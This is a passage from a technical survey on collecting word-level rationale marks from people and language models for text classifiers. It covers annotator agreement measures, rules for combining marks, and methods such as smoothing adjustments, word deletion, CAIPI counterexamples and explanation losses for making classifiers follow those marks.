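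The instructions given to a model greatly affected its marking. In a preliminary test on the automatic reports, removing the detailed guidelines cut Llama 3.3's F1 from 0.20 to 0.11. Asking it to reason step by step cut the score to 0.09, because it generated arguments for leaving real errors unmarked. These scores are low partly because the measure requires the right type of error as well as overlapping text.

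Marking the reasons for a label seems to be easier. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to highlight words in film-review sentences and in ungrammatical sentences. Mihaila first compared several models with human marks on hate speech, then refined the instructions using 30 hand-marked examples for each new task. With the best of seven prompts, the model's marks matched people's as follows:

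| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

For sentiment, then, people had not marked 42% of the words that the model marked. A summary table in the same paper gives slightly different F1 scores, 0.69 for sentiment and 0.81 for grammar, but the order is the same. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may match people more closely.

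The marks were cheap, but Mihaila stopped at about 6,000 training sentences for sentiment because of the model's usage fees. Mihaila also discarded every sentence for which the model predicted the wrong label. This precaution is sensible, but it tends to remove difficult texts, for which marks may be most valuable.

A language model may also refuse to mark abusive text. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier explanation method that asks a language model to paraphrase each text. The method failed on 86% of the hateful and offensive posts, probably because of the model's safety filters, but on none of the film-review sentences. Highlighting abuse is less likely to trigger a refusal than rewriting it, and Mihaila did get marks for hate speech. Still, anyone building a moderation tool should count the refusals before relying on a model for marks.

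Someone also has to explain to a language model what a label means to a particular user. The names of Alice's folders alone wouldn't explain why she had one named after a colleague.

### When people check a model's marks

The obvious compromise is to let a language model mark the words and have people correct them. *EviDx* (2026) did something similar with medical cases. A language model helped extract the passages that supported each diagnosis, and physicians reviewed 515 of them from 100 cases. They rated the passages as both relevant and useful in 91.8% of 1,545 judgements. A majority found nothing missing in 83 cases and a minor omission in 13, and there was no majority in the other four.

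These are good results, but the physicians were judging highlights the model had already made. They might have highlighted other passages if they had started with unmarked text, and it is harder to notice a passage the model missed than to approve one it highlighted.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much such suggestions influence people. They had 410 crowd workers choose themes for quotations from community conversations, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Some saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either in a list or already selected on the form. The table shows the results for the main set of quotations.

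| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quotation | 54 s | 66 to 79 s |
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28 to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1, with people's majority choices as the right answers | 0.47 | 0.79 |

People took longer with the suggestions, partly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and agreed with one another more, but the agreement rose mainly because they had all seen the same suggestions, so it isn't the sign of good data it would normally be. The most serious consequence, shown in the last row, is that GPT-4 appeared far more accurate although its answers hadn't changed, because the people supplying the correct answers had copied many of them from GPT-4.

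The same thing could easily happen when people choose relevant words, since that task also has several defensible answers. Choosing themes is a different task, though, and specialists may resist suggestions better than crowd workers do. Adding a written justification to the highlights may strengthen the effect, since *Arguments that Alter Minds* found that arguments written by language models sway people's judgements of how plausible an answer is.

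Mihaila's paper shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether this has happened. Two people marked the film-review sentences, with an agreement score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The main text says that they marked the sentences independently, but the appendix says that they verified marks the language model had made. If the appendix is right, some of their agreement may have come from the model. The *LIME-LLM* paper reports the same score and has the same discrepancy.

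Suggestions can also correct oversights. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that labelled sentences by what they reveal about the speaker. The labels the original annotators applied were usually right, but for many categories they had missed about half the cases. In one missed case, a language model flagged "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as suggesting a vegetarian speaker. The figure of half exaggerates how often annotators miss cases, because it comes from sentences selected largely for disagreements with the model. Even so, a model seems useful for finding what people have overlooked.

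The project had people give their own answers before they saw the model's, which kept this benefit while reducing the influence of suggestions. For word marks, this means marking every text by hand, which removes most of the saving. A developer can instead have people mark only a sample unaided. At $15 an hour, two crowd workers who take 100 seconds per text could each mark 100 texts for a total of about $83. If their marks agree with the model's about as well as with each other's, the model can mark the rest.

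If people check marks made by a model, the developer can add some that are plainly wrong and count how many the checkers remove. Checkers who leave most of the wrong marks in place are doing very little to improve the model's work.

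## Measuring agreement and combining marks

When several people mark the same text, they rarely choose exactly the same words, so a developer needs a way to measure how far they agree and a rule for combining their marks into one set.

### Overlap and alpha

Suppose three people mark the words that make a ten-word post abusive. A marks words 3 and 4, B marks 3, 4 and 5, and C marks 4 and 9. The simplest measure of agreement between two people is overlap, also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of words both marked divided by the number at least one marked.

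| Pair | Both marked | At least one marked | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 |
| A and C | 4 | 3, 4, 9 | 0.33 |
| B and C | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 9 | 0.25 |

The average overlap is 0.42, but this is not corrected for chance. If two people each mark a share p of the words at random, their overlap will be about p / (2 − p). That is 0.11 if they mark a fifth of the words and 0.33 if they mark half, so people who mark more words seem to agree more.

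Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance and works with any number of people:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Three people form three pairs, so ten words give 30 comparisons. The pairs differ in six of them (two each for words 3, 5 and 9), so the observed disagreement is 0.20. Of the 30 individual judgements, 7 were marks and 23 were not. Two judgements drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 7 × 23 / (30 × 29), or 0.37. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 / 0.37, or 0.46. The percentage of matching judgements is 80%, but most of those matches are on words that nobody marked.

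Alpha still depends on the length of the text. If the post had 20 more words that nobody marked, alpha would rise to 0.54, but the overlaps would stay the same.

Measured agreement also depends on what counts as a match. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), annotators marked the arguments in contributions to citizen consultations. Their F1 was 0.72 when two passages counted as a match if they overlapped by half, and 0.42 when they had to be identical. In *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) list at least half a dozen agreement measures that researchers use. They found that agreement on rationales is often low by these measures but usually better than chance.

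### How agreement varies by task

The table shows alpha for four collections of texts. The first two figures come from Mihaila, and the others from *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

| Texts | Alpha for words | Who marked them |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.84 | Two people, apparently checking a language model's marks |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.64 | Two people, apparently checking a language model's marks |
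| Instagram comments in Portuguese | 0.62 | Two experts |
| Hateful and offensive posts in English | 0.49 | Two or three crowd workers |

It makes sense that sentiment comes first, since film reviews contain obvious cues such as "excellent" and "terrible", as Mihaila and colleagues point out. But the first two figures are probably too high if both people started from the model's marks, and the grammar figure is based on only 51 sentences.

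Even the ranking of tasks by agreement can depend on how a study is set up. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) found more agreement on common-sense questions than on film reviews. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) took questions from the same collection and found less agreement on them than on reviews of products and services. Chiang and Lee told people the right answer and corrected for chance agreement, while Jakobsen and colleagues let people choose their own answers and used F1, which doesn't correct for chance.

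The English posts come from the *HateXplain* dataset (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), and papers disagree about its alpha. Mihaila gives 0.46 for the words and credits the original paper, but that figure is almost certainly the agreement on labels. Mathew and colleagues report it just after describing how three workers classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they compare it with the figure for an earlier dataset that had no rationales. Muscato and colleagues report 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for words, so 0.49 is the figure to use for rationales.

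Muscato and colleagues also report an average overlap of 0.35 for these posts. Workers highlighted about 5.5 of the 23 words in a typical post, and two people marking that many at random would overlap by about 0.13. The workers therefore agreed more than chance would predict, though they often disagreed about exactly which words to include.

More guidance can raise low agreement on hate speech. In *X-MuTeST*, three annotators marked the dataset again after extra guidance sessions, which raised their agreement to a level usually described as substantial in all three languages. However, guidance can also teach people to suppress a real difference of opinion, and the score alone doesn't show whether this happened or the marking improved.

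### Carelessness and vague instructions

Some people disagree with the others because they aren't doing the task. Chiang and Lee hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and warned them that a submission with no marks would be rejected. For common-sense questions, about 17% of submissions were still empty among workers with an approval rate above 80% for past work, compared with about 1.7% among those above 95%. Some workers at every level marked just the first word or scattered their marks over punctuation and words like "the". Chiang and Lee eventually gave candidates ten trial tasks and chose those who took a reasonable time and consistently gave valid answers.

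They then had these better workers mark 100 film-review sentences under seven sets of instructions, with three people per sentence.

| Instruction | Words marked | Marks on words like "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a word if removing it would make you less confident of the label | 21% | 10% |
| Four vague wordings, such as words that "support" the sentiment | 29 to 38% | 17 to 27% |
| Vague wording with examples of short marks | 36% | 24% |
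| Vague wording with examples of long marks | 45% | 28% |

The question about removing a word produced the best agreement on these sentences. Adding examples to a vague instruction changed how much people marked but didn't make them agree more. Most of these patterns did not hold for the common-sense questions, so a developer should try the wording on a few texts first.

People who mark different amounts of text can seem to disagree more than they do. Words marked under the removal question tended to be a subset of those marked under other instructions. If one person marks 21% of a text and another marks the same words plus enough others to reach 45%, their overlap is only 0.47, even though they agree on the most important words.

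The removal question can miss relevant words. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "excellent", removing either word leaves the label just as clear, so an annotator who follows the instruction literally might mark neither. A developer who wants every relevant word marked has to ask for that explicitly. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that few studies do, and that most ask only for enough to support the label. They also describe a study of legal documents in which some annotators reasoned "holistically" and others gave the bare minimum.

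Asking annotators to review their disagreements can show how many are real. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning in toxic comments, annotators sorted their conflicting answers into errors, differences of interpretation, and answers that could both be right. Before the review, they had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were differences of interpretation. These annotators answered questions rather than marking words, but the same review would work for marks.

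### Different thresholds

People can also notice the same words and still choose different labels. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked at HateXplain posts that some workers called hateful, others called offensive, and none called "normal". Among pairs of workers who gave different labels, 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5 in the words they highlighted, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that these workers had different thresholds for hate speech, and that careless reading is a less likely explanation.

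Different thresholds probably explain many of these cases, but the overlap is weak evidence for this because it was about the same whether or not two people agreed on the label. It averaged 0.568 for pairs who gave the same label and 0.586 for pairs who gave different labels, and the difference wasn't significant.

The way workers highlighted the posts may explain why. Mathew and colleagues say at one point that workers highlighted the reasons for their own decision. But in describing the procedure, they say that workers highlighted words that could justify the final class, chosen by majority, and that the person highlighting a post wasn't always one of those who had labelled it. If so, when the majority called a post hateful, a worker who had called it offensive may have highlighted reasons to call it hateful, as the others did.

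Careless workers could also produce a high overlap by marking only the slurs. Three words, most of them slurs, account for highlights in 30% of the hateful posts, and another three in 47% of the offensive ones.

Some of the labels also appear to be plain errors. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts where a classifier had disagreed with the HateXplain label. They judged 335 of the labels problematic, which is 17% of the whole test set, but they were also applying their own thresholds. A better test would be to have the original annotators label the posts again a few weeks later. Those with a different threshold should give the same answer, while those who had misread a post probably wouldn't.

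### Differences between groups

Jakobsen and colleagues tested whether people from different backgrounds mark different words. They recruited Black, Latino and White annotators in two age groups, under 36 and over 37, and had one person from each of the six groups mark every text. They compared marks only on the 522 of 1,243 texts that all six people had labelled the same way, to avoid confusing disagreement about words with disagreement about labels.

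Young Black annotators agreed least with the other groups, especially on sentiment, while White annotators were on average closer to everyone else. On the film reviews, the low agreement may be partly because young Black annotators marked fewer words, 25% compared with an average of 30%. But on the product and service reviews they marked 32.5%, close to the average of 31.9%, so the share of words marked can't explain the low agreement there.

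Only one person from each group marked each text, so a disagreement on a single text might reflect the two individuals rather than their groups. The averages are more reliable because they draw on 26 to 50 people per group for each collection. If a developer combines marks by vote, a word noticed mainly by one group will usually be left out, even when everyone agrees on the label.

### Union, majority or intersection

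The union keeps every word that anyone marked, the majority rule keeps those that more than half the people marked, and the intersection keeps only those that everyone marked. To compare these rules, suppose a post has 5 relevant words and 18 irrelevant ones, and three people mark it independently. Each person marks a relevant word 60% of the time and an irrelevant word 5% of the time.

| Rule | Words kept in the ten-word example | Relevant words kept (of 5) | Irrelevant words kept (of 18) |
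|---|---|---|---|
| One person only | Depends on the person | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Union | 3, 4, 5, 9 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Majority | 3, 4 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Intersection | 4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The union works best when people are careful but miss some words, or when different groups notice different words. It works badly when people are careless. If each person marked 20% of the irrelevant words, the union would keep 8.8 of them and the majority 1.9. Majority voting removes most individual mistakes, but it also discards words that only a minority recognises as relevant. The intersection gives a short list of words that are nearly certain to be relevant, but one person who marks only the first word of a post can leave it empty.

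Kamp and colleagues compared the union with the intersection on HateXplain, using four small language models. Training on the union mostly gave better results, and they conclude that disputed words are worth keeping. In all four models, the union's words on their own also supported the right label better than the intersection's. This is partly to be expected, because the union contains all the words in the intersection plus others. The experiment covered only one dataset and didn't include majority voting, the obvious compromise.

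Muscato and colleagues did include it. They trained some classifiers to predict labels and marks together, and others to predict the marks first.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy with majority marks | Accuracy with union marks |
|---|---|---|
| English, together | 0.696 | 0.674 |
| English, marks first | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| Portuguese, together | 0.904 | 0.897 |
| Portuguese, marks first | 0.902 | 0.899 |

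The majority won all four comparisons, but three of the margins are about five texts or fewer. Muscato and colleagues also used a single random seed, so another run could reverse those three results. The Portuguese comments had only two annotators, so a majority required both, and "majority" there presumably means the intersection of their marks. If so, the Portuguese result points slightly in the opposite direction from Kamp and colleagues' English result.

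These figures are weak evidence. In the same study, the method that learns labels and marks together was 90.4% accurate on the Portuguese comments with either majority marks or randomly chosen words. If random marks do as well as real ones, accuracy on this test can't show which rule for combining marks is better.

The choice between the union and the majority of people's marks depends on why they disagree. A developer can reasonably use the union after screening out careless workers and giving clear instructions, but the majority is safer with unscreened crowd workers. The intersection of three or more people's marks leaves too few marks to train on, but it is useful for finding clear examples for the instructions.

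All this evidence concerns words that people marked as relevant. When people strike out irrelevant words instead, taking the union of their marks removes every word that anyone objected to, including useful ones. But a vote could leave in a shortcut that only one person recognised, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup data. A sensible approach is to collect every objection and have a developer check each word before removing it.

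### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also avoid choosing and keep the share of people who marked each word. In the ten-word example, word 4 gets 1, word 3 gets 0.67, words 5 and 9 get 0.33, and the rest get 0. Mathew and colleagues turn these shares into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a word = exp(share / T) / sum of exp(share / T) over all words

T is a setting called the temperature. When T is 1, word 4 gets 20% of the weight, and the six words nobody marked get 45% between them. When T is 0.2, word 4 gets 77% and the six unmarked words get 3%. Anyone who keeps the shares therefore still has to decide how much a minority's marks should count.

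Muscato and colleagues conclude that such graded marks generally work better, but their results are mixed. They scored each classifier on how closely its predictions matched the mix of labels people had given. With graded data, the method that learns labels and marks together improved from 0.644 to as much as 0.702 on the English posts, while the other method fell from 0.688 to 0.655. The graded data included graded labels as well as graded marks, so the changes may come entirely from the labels.

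For labels alone, Muhumuza and colleagues found that keeping the disagreement made little difference to accuracy. A classifier trained on majority labels was 80.1% accurate on posts that all the workers had labelled the same way and 57.9% on the others. Training on the mix of labels gave 80.2% and 57.7%. This is less surprising given that the test still treated the majority label as correct. When two workers out of three agree, a worker picked at random from the three matches the majority only 67% of the time. The classifier's confidence in its wrong answers on posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive did change, falling from 0.71 to 0.65.

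Disagreement also affects how a developer scores a model's explanations. An explanation that highlights words 3, 4 and 5 of the example post has an F1 of 0.86 against the union, 0.80 against the majority and 0.50 against the intersection. Against the three people separately, it scores 0.80, 1.00 and 0.40. Chiang and Lee count only the closest match among the three people, which would give this explanation a perfect score. Reporting the average and the lowest score as well would show whose reasons the model fails to match.

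### With one annotator per text

Many projects can afford only one annotator per text. The developer then has no marks to compare or combine, and can't tell whether an unusual mark is a slip or a reasonable opinion that others share. Checking that people agree on the labels doesn't solve this, because Jakobsen and colleagues found that people marked different words even in texts whose labels they all agreed on.

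The developer can still run some checks. If the developer assigns texts at random, everyone should mark roughly the same share of words, so a person who marks 45% when the others mark 21% is probably following a different rule. Giving someone the same text twice, some weeks apart, shows how consistent that person is. The developer can also check whether different people mark the same word when it appears in different texts.

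It is better to have two or three people mark a small shared sample, perhaps 50 texts, and divide the rest among them. The sample gives an estimate of agreement for the whole project and shows who marks too little or too much. Kamp and colleagues suspect that a lone annotator does more harm by marking too few words than too many, since nobody else will supply the missing ones. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, but asking a lone annotator to mark every relevant word adds little work, and the developer can discard the weaker ones later.

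## Applying marks to simple models and to training data

Once the marks are final, the developer has to make the classifier follow them. The developer can directly change the numbers attached to a word if the classifier is simple, or change the training texts and retrain, which is possible with any classifier. Neither approach needs a new training algorithm, so both are easy to try.

### Turning a slider into word counts

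EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how likely each word is in each class by counting:

probability of a word in a class = (F + p) / (T + P)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the labelled messages of that class, and T is the sum of these counts for all the words on the program's list. The smoothing term p is usually 1, and P is the sum of the smoothing terms for all the words. Without smoothing, a word that had never occurred in a class would have a probability of zero there. The program multiplies the word probabilities, so a single zero would rule out the class whatever else the message contained.

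A smoothing term of 1 has the same effect as one extra occurrence of the word, which Kulesza and colleagues call a virtual occurrence. When a user drags up the hockey bar for "canadian", EluciDebug adds virtual occurrences of that word to the hockey class. Suppose the list has 10 words that together occur 200 times in each class, and "canadian" accounts for three of those occurrences in hockey and one in baseball.

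| Hockey smoothing term for "canadian" | Probability in hockey | Probability in baseball | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3 + 1) / (200 + 10) = 1.90% | (1 + 1) / (200 + 10) = 0.95% | 2.0 |
| 5 | (3 + 5) / (200 + 14) = 3.74% | 0.95% | 3.9 |

The classifier counts a word every time it occurs. If a message contains "canadian" three times, this adjustment raises the word's evidence for hockey from 8:1 to about 60:1.

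Virtual occurrences also increase P, which lowers the probability of the other nine words in hockey. An increase from 210 to 214 hardly matters, but an exaggerated adjustment can spoil predictions even for messages that don't contain the adjusted word. If the user raised the smoothing term for "canadian" to 100, the bottom of the fraction would be 309, and each of the other words would lose about a third of its probability in hockey. For a message that contained five of those words but not "canadian", the odds of hockey would fall to about a seventh of what they had been.

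With a fixed smoothing term, the user's adjustment would have less effect as labels accumulated. With ten times as many labelled messages in the same proportions, "canadian" would occur 30 times in hockey and 10 times in baseball. The adjustment would then raise the ratio by only 13%, from 2.8 to 3.2, whereas it nearly doubled the ratio with the smaller set.

EluciDebug prevents this by recalculating the smoothing terms after each new label so that p / F and P / T stay constant. In the example, p would grow from 5 to 50 and P from 14 to 140, which gives a hockey probability of 80 / 2,140, still 3.74%. Kulesza and colleagues wanted the program always to act on feedback, because research on thermostats that learn had found that people stop giving feedback to a system that seems to ignore it.

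However, it makes sense to let an adjustment fade, because smoothing represents a guess from before there was much data, and real counts should eventually outweigh a bad guess. If the ratios stay constant, a user's misjudgement of "canadian" lasts until someone moves the bar back. Also, p / F is undefined for a word that hasn't yet occurred in a class, such as one the user has just typed in, so anyone copying the method needs a separate rule for new words.

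### Changing a word's weight by 20%

Smith-Renner and colleagues applied their participants' chosen words with a simpler rule, raising a word's weight by 20% for the class the participant named and lowering it by 20% for the other class. If the weight is the word's probability, this multiplies the ratio between the classes by 1.2 / 0.8, or 1.5. For "canadian", the ratio would rise from 2 to 3.

The rule ignores how wrong the classifier was and how much evidence it had. If the classifier has wrongly learned that a word favours baseball by 4 to 1, the word still favours baseball by 2.7 to 1 after the correction. The rule also moves a reliable estimate, based on hundreds of occurrences, as far as an estimate based on two.

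Smith-Renner and colleagues don't justify the figure of 20%. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that it produced good results, but it isn't clear to them why or whether another figure would do better. A developer can try several factors, such as 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4, and compare them on labelled texts kept out of training.

Anyone who copies the rule also has to decide what happens when a person names the same word more than once. If the rule applies each time, naming a word in five emails changes its ratio by a factor of 7.6. Many programs also store the logarithm of each probability, which is a negative number. Multiplying −4 by 1.2 gives −4.8, which makes the word less likely instead of more likely, so the developer must adjust the probability itself.

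### Deleting words and retraining

If people have marked a word as irrelevant, the developer can delete it from every training text and train again. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on the classifier that relied on "Posting" and was 57.3% accurate on web pages about atheism and Christianity. They showed each crowd worker ten newsgroup posts, each with an explanation that listed ten words, and asked which words to delete. The workers didn't know the web pages existed.

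Ten workers took part in the first round, and the researchers trained a separate classifier on each worker's version of the data. They then showed each classifier to five more people, which produced 50 classifiers, and repeated the step to produce 250. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, or about two seconds per displayed word.

Average accuracy on the web pages rose after every round, and the differences between classifiers shrank. Ribeiro and colleagues plot these accuracies without stating the final figure, so the workers' result is hard to compare exactly with the 69.0% the researchers achieved by cleaning the data themselves. Choosing posts whose explanations covered many important words worked better than choosing posts at random. It also led workers to delete more words, an average of 200 over the three rounds compared with 157.

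Three rounds could show at most 300 different words, so with the better selection method people rejected at least two thirds of the words they saw. Such heavy deletion probably removed some useful words. When early workers chose badly, later ones often made up for it, but only by deleting more, because a deleted word never appears in a later explanation and so nobody can restore it.

Several rounds are necessary because shortcuts overlap. "Posting" and "Host" come from the same line of the message header. If people remove one of these words, the classifier can still rely on the other, which they may not see until the first is gone.

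Deleting a word does the most harm when the word is irrelevant in some texts and important in others. In a post about Christianity, for example, "host" can mean communion bread. Suppose a classifier ignores capital letters, and "host" occurs 90 times in the atheism posts, always in a header, and 30 times in the Christian posts, always about communion. If the two classes contain similar numbers of words and the smoothing term is 1, the possible treatments of "host" have very different effects on a new post about communion.

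| Treatment of "host" | Evidence it provides in the new post |
|---|---|
| Keep it everywhere | 2.9 to 1 for atheism |
| Delete it everywhere | None |
| Delete it only from headers | About 31 to 1 for Christianity |

Deleting the word everywhere is better than leaving it alone, but it discards a strong clue. Deleting a word that was mostly useful, such as the name of Alice's colleague, would be worse. When people have judged a word in a particular text, the developer should check how other texts use it before deleting it everywhere.

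If a developer deletes a word such as "posting" from the training texts, a classifier with a fixed word list will ignore it in new texts too. A pretrained neural network won't learn to ignore the word this way, because it already has numbers that represent it. The developer would also have to delete the word from incoming texts, which can leave ungrammatical sentences.

### Adding altered copies

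Instead of deleting a word everywhere, a developer can add copies of a text in which only that word has changed. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, call these copies counterexamples and their procedure CAIPI. It has five steps:

1. The program trains on the labelled texts and picks an unlabelled one, usually one it is unsure about.
2. It predicts a label and uses LIME to show the words behind the prediction.
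3. The person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but some of the words are irrelevant, the person marks those words.
4. For each marked word, the program makes a set number of copies of the text. It changes or removes the word in each copy and keeps the label.
5. The program adds the text and its copies to the training data, trains again and returns to the first step.

With three copies per word, marking four words adds 12 texts. In CAIPI, users don't mark words when the predicted label is wrong, although mistakes can also reveal words the model shouldn't rely on, as in the case of Bob's message about a pitcher. A developer could ask users for both a new label and marks in these cases.

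To even out LIME's variation between runs, Teso and Kersting ran it ten times on each text and kept the words it picked most often. They also suggest giving the copies less weight in training if the marks may be unreliable. In a longer version of the paper, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), they recommend hiding explanations for the first few rounds, when the classifier has learned so little that its reasons may only confuse people.

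A small example shows why the copies work and how they can fail. Suppose a classifier adds up the weights of the words in a text, and training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every atheism text a total of at least 1. The only atheism text contains "atheist", "Posting" and "Host", and a person marks the last two words as irrelevant.

| Training texts | Weight of "atheist" | Weight of "Posting" | Weight of "Host" |
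|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Plus a copy without "Posting" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Plus two copies, each without one marked word | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Plus one copy without either marked word | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The copy without "Posting" removes that word's weight but increases the weight of "Host". With a separate copy for each marked word, as in CAIPI, both irrelevant words end up with their original weights, because each copy still contains one of them. A copy without either word solves the problem, so a developer should add one whenever a person marks several words in the same text.

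If training minimises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes instead of their squares, the two separate copies are enough to give "atheist" a weight of 1 and the other words 0. Teso and Kersting found a similar difference in an experiment with small coloured images whose labels fitted two rules equally well. Corrections had little effect on a classifier that minimised squared weights, but they moved one that minimised absolute weights towards whichever rule they favoured.

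Their largest measured gain also came from images. They took 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes and added a small patch to a corner of each. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch depended on the class, so the patch alone was enough to identify the class. The shade was random in the test pictures. The researchers then added copies of every training picture in which the patch had a random shade.

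| Correction | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| One copy per picture | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| Three copies per picture | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Five copies per picture | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Explanation loss instead of copies | 89.8% | 85.3% |

Adding one copy of each picture brought most of the gain. Adding five copies makes the training set six times as large but improves the result by only 3.7 points more than adding one.

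Text classifiers may not benefit as much as image classifiers. A patch with a random shade often has the shade that normally goes with another class, so the altered copies of an image provide counterexamples to the shortcut. Removing a word from copies of a post provides none. Almost every post that contains "Posting" would still be about atheism, so a classifier could go on treating the word as evidence. A developer could break the link by also inserting the word into copies of the Christian posts.

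Teso and Kersting tested corrections on the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, with a program in place of a person. They used a statistical method to select about a fifth of the words as relevant. The program gave the correct label and marked every displayed word outside that set as irrelevant. With these corrections, the words that LIME displayed matched the relevant set better, both in the test posts and in the posts used to collect corrections.

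That result is weak evidence for using CAIPI with people:

- The simulated person never missed an irrelevant word or struck out a relevant one.
- Methods for selecting words statistically favour those that help predict the label, which shortcuts do as well. The simulated person might have approved of "Posting", although the researchers had already removed the headers that contained it.
- Instead of making ordinary altered copies, the researchers adapted the method that Zaidan and colleagues had developed for rationales.
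- The improvement they describe is in the explanations. A better match with the relevant words doesn't guarantee more accurate labels.

The only people in the study were 17 students, who watched a made-up program learn and answered questions about it. Without explanations, 35% believed it had learned the right rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations eventually showed the right rule and fell to 12% when they didn't, although the predictions were the same each time. Explanations can therefore help people notice that a program is right for the wrong reasons, but the students didn't correct anything.

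In *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*, Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid (2022) compared CAIPI with their own method, SemanticPush, on tasks with more than two classes. SemanticPush clearly did better, especially in the early rounds, and needed fewer texts to reach high accuracy.

### Constraints and co-training

Another approach treats people's feedback as constraints on the classifier. A constraint might require "resume" to be evidence for the Resumes folder. The training algorithm then searches for the word probabilities that best fit the labelled messages without breaking any constraint. Unlike the other methods here, this approach changes that algorithm, though only for a simple classifier.

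Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008), in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, give a second reason why following people's suggestions strictly had made their email classifier less accurate. The constraints were often redundant, but they could also force the classifier to use poor estimates. For example, one type of constraint required a word the user had promoted to be better evidence than the ten most informative words the user hadn't mentioned. If the promoted word was a weak clue, the classifier had to give it too much weight or give ten better words too little.

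The researchers then tried user co-training, which uses people's words to help label messages that nobody has read. Each word a person adds or promotes gets a score between 0 and 2 for a folder. For each unlabelled message, the program adds up the scores of its words for each folder. The message's margin is the highest total minus the second-highest. If those totals are 2.5 for Resumes and 0.8 for Enron News, the margin is 1.7. The program adds the ten messages with the largest margins to the training set, labelled with their highest-scoring folders, and trains the naive Bayes classifier on the larger set.

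In the experiment, the classifier started with 50 labelled emails in five folders. Students had 40 minutes to correct its folder choices and its words on another 50 emails, and the researchers tested the results on 1,051 more. Thirty students provided usable data. Adding the word feedback gave a better classifier than the student's folder choices alone in 60% of cases. But the effect on accuracy ranged from a 47% fall to a 45% rise, so a developer could not count on any one person's word feedback to improve the classifier.

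The students were sorting other people's email, and only 64.2% of their folder choices matched the original owners'. They might have chosen better words to mark in their own messages. Students who spent longer between filing emails tended to end up with more accurate classifiers, so haste may also have lowered accuracy.

In co-training, one bad word can produce ten wrong labels, and the classifier is then trained on them as if they were correct. A developer can reduce this risk by having a person check the ten messages before the program adds them to the training data. This would take less than two minutes at the labelling speed Settles measured.

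## Training neural networks to follow marks

A developer can change a neural network's training procedure by adding an explanation loss, which penalizes attributions that disagree with people's marks. The network has no count or weight for "Posting" that the developer could change directly, and deleting the word or adding altered copies changes only the texts the network learns from.

### How the penalty works

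Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, each meant to lower a number called the loss. The usual classification loss for a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. It is 0.22 when that probability is 80% and 2.3 when it is 10%. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the combined objective as

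total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

where λ (lambda) is a number the developer chooses. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training.

Suppose a network correctly calls the review "a truly superb film" favourable, with attributions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 for the four words. A person marks only "superb" as relevant, so its target is 1 and the other targets are 0. One common explanation loss is the mean absolute error, the average distance between attributions and targets:

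(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.4

If the network gives the right label a probability of 80% and λ is 1, the total loss is 0.22 for the label plus 0.40 for the explanation, or 0.62. The last two columns below show how strongly the explanation loss pushes each attribution towards its target, measured by how fast the loss falls as the attribution moves closer.

| Word | Attribution | Target | Direction | Absolute error | Squared error |
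|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | Down | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| truly | 0.2 | 0 | Down | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| superb | 0.2 | 1 | Up | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| film | 0.5 | 0 | Down | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Absolute error pushes every word equally hard until it reaches its target, while squared error pushes harder on words further from theirs. With either one, the actual changes can differ from these pushes, because training can only alter parameters that affect many words and texts.

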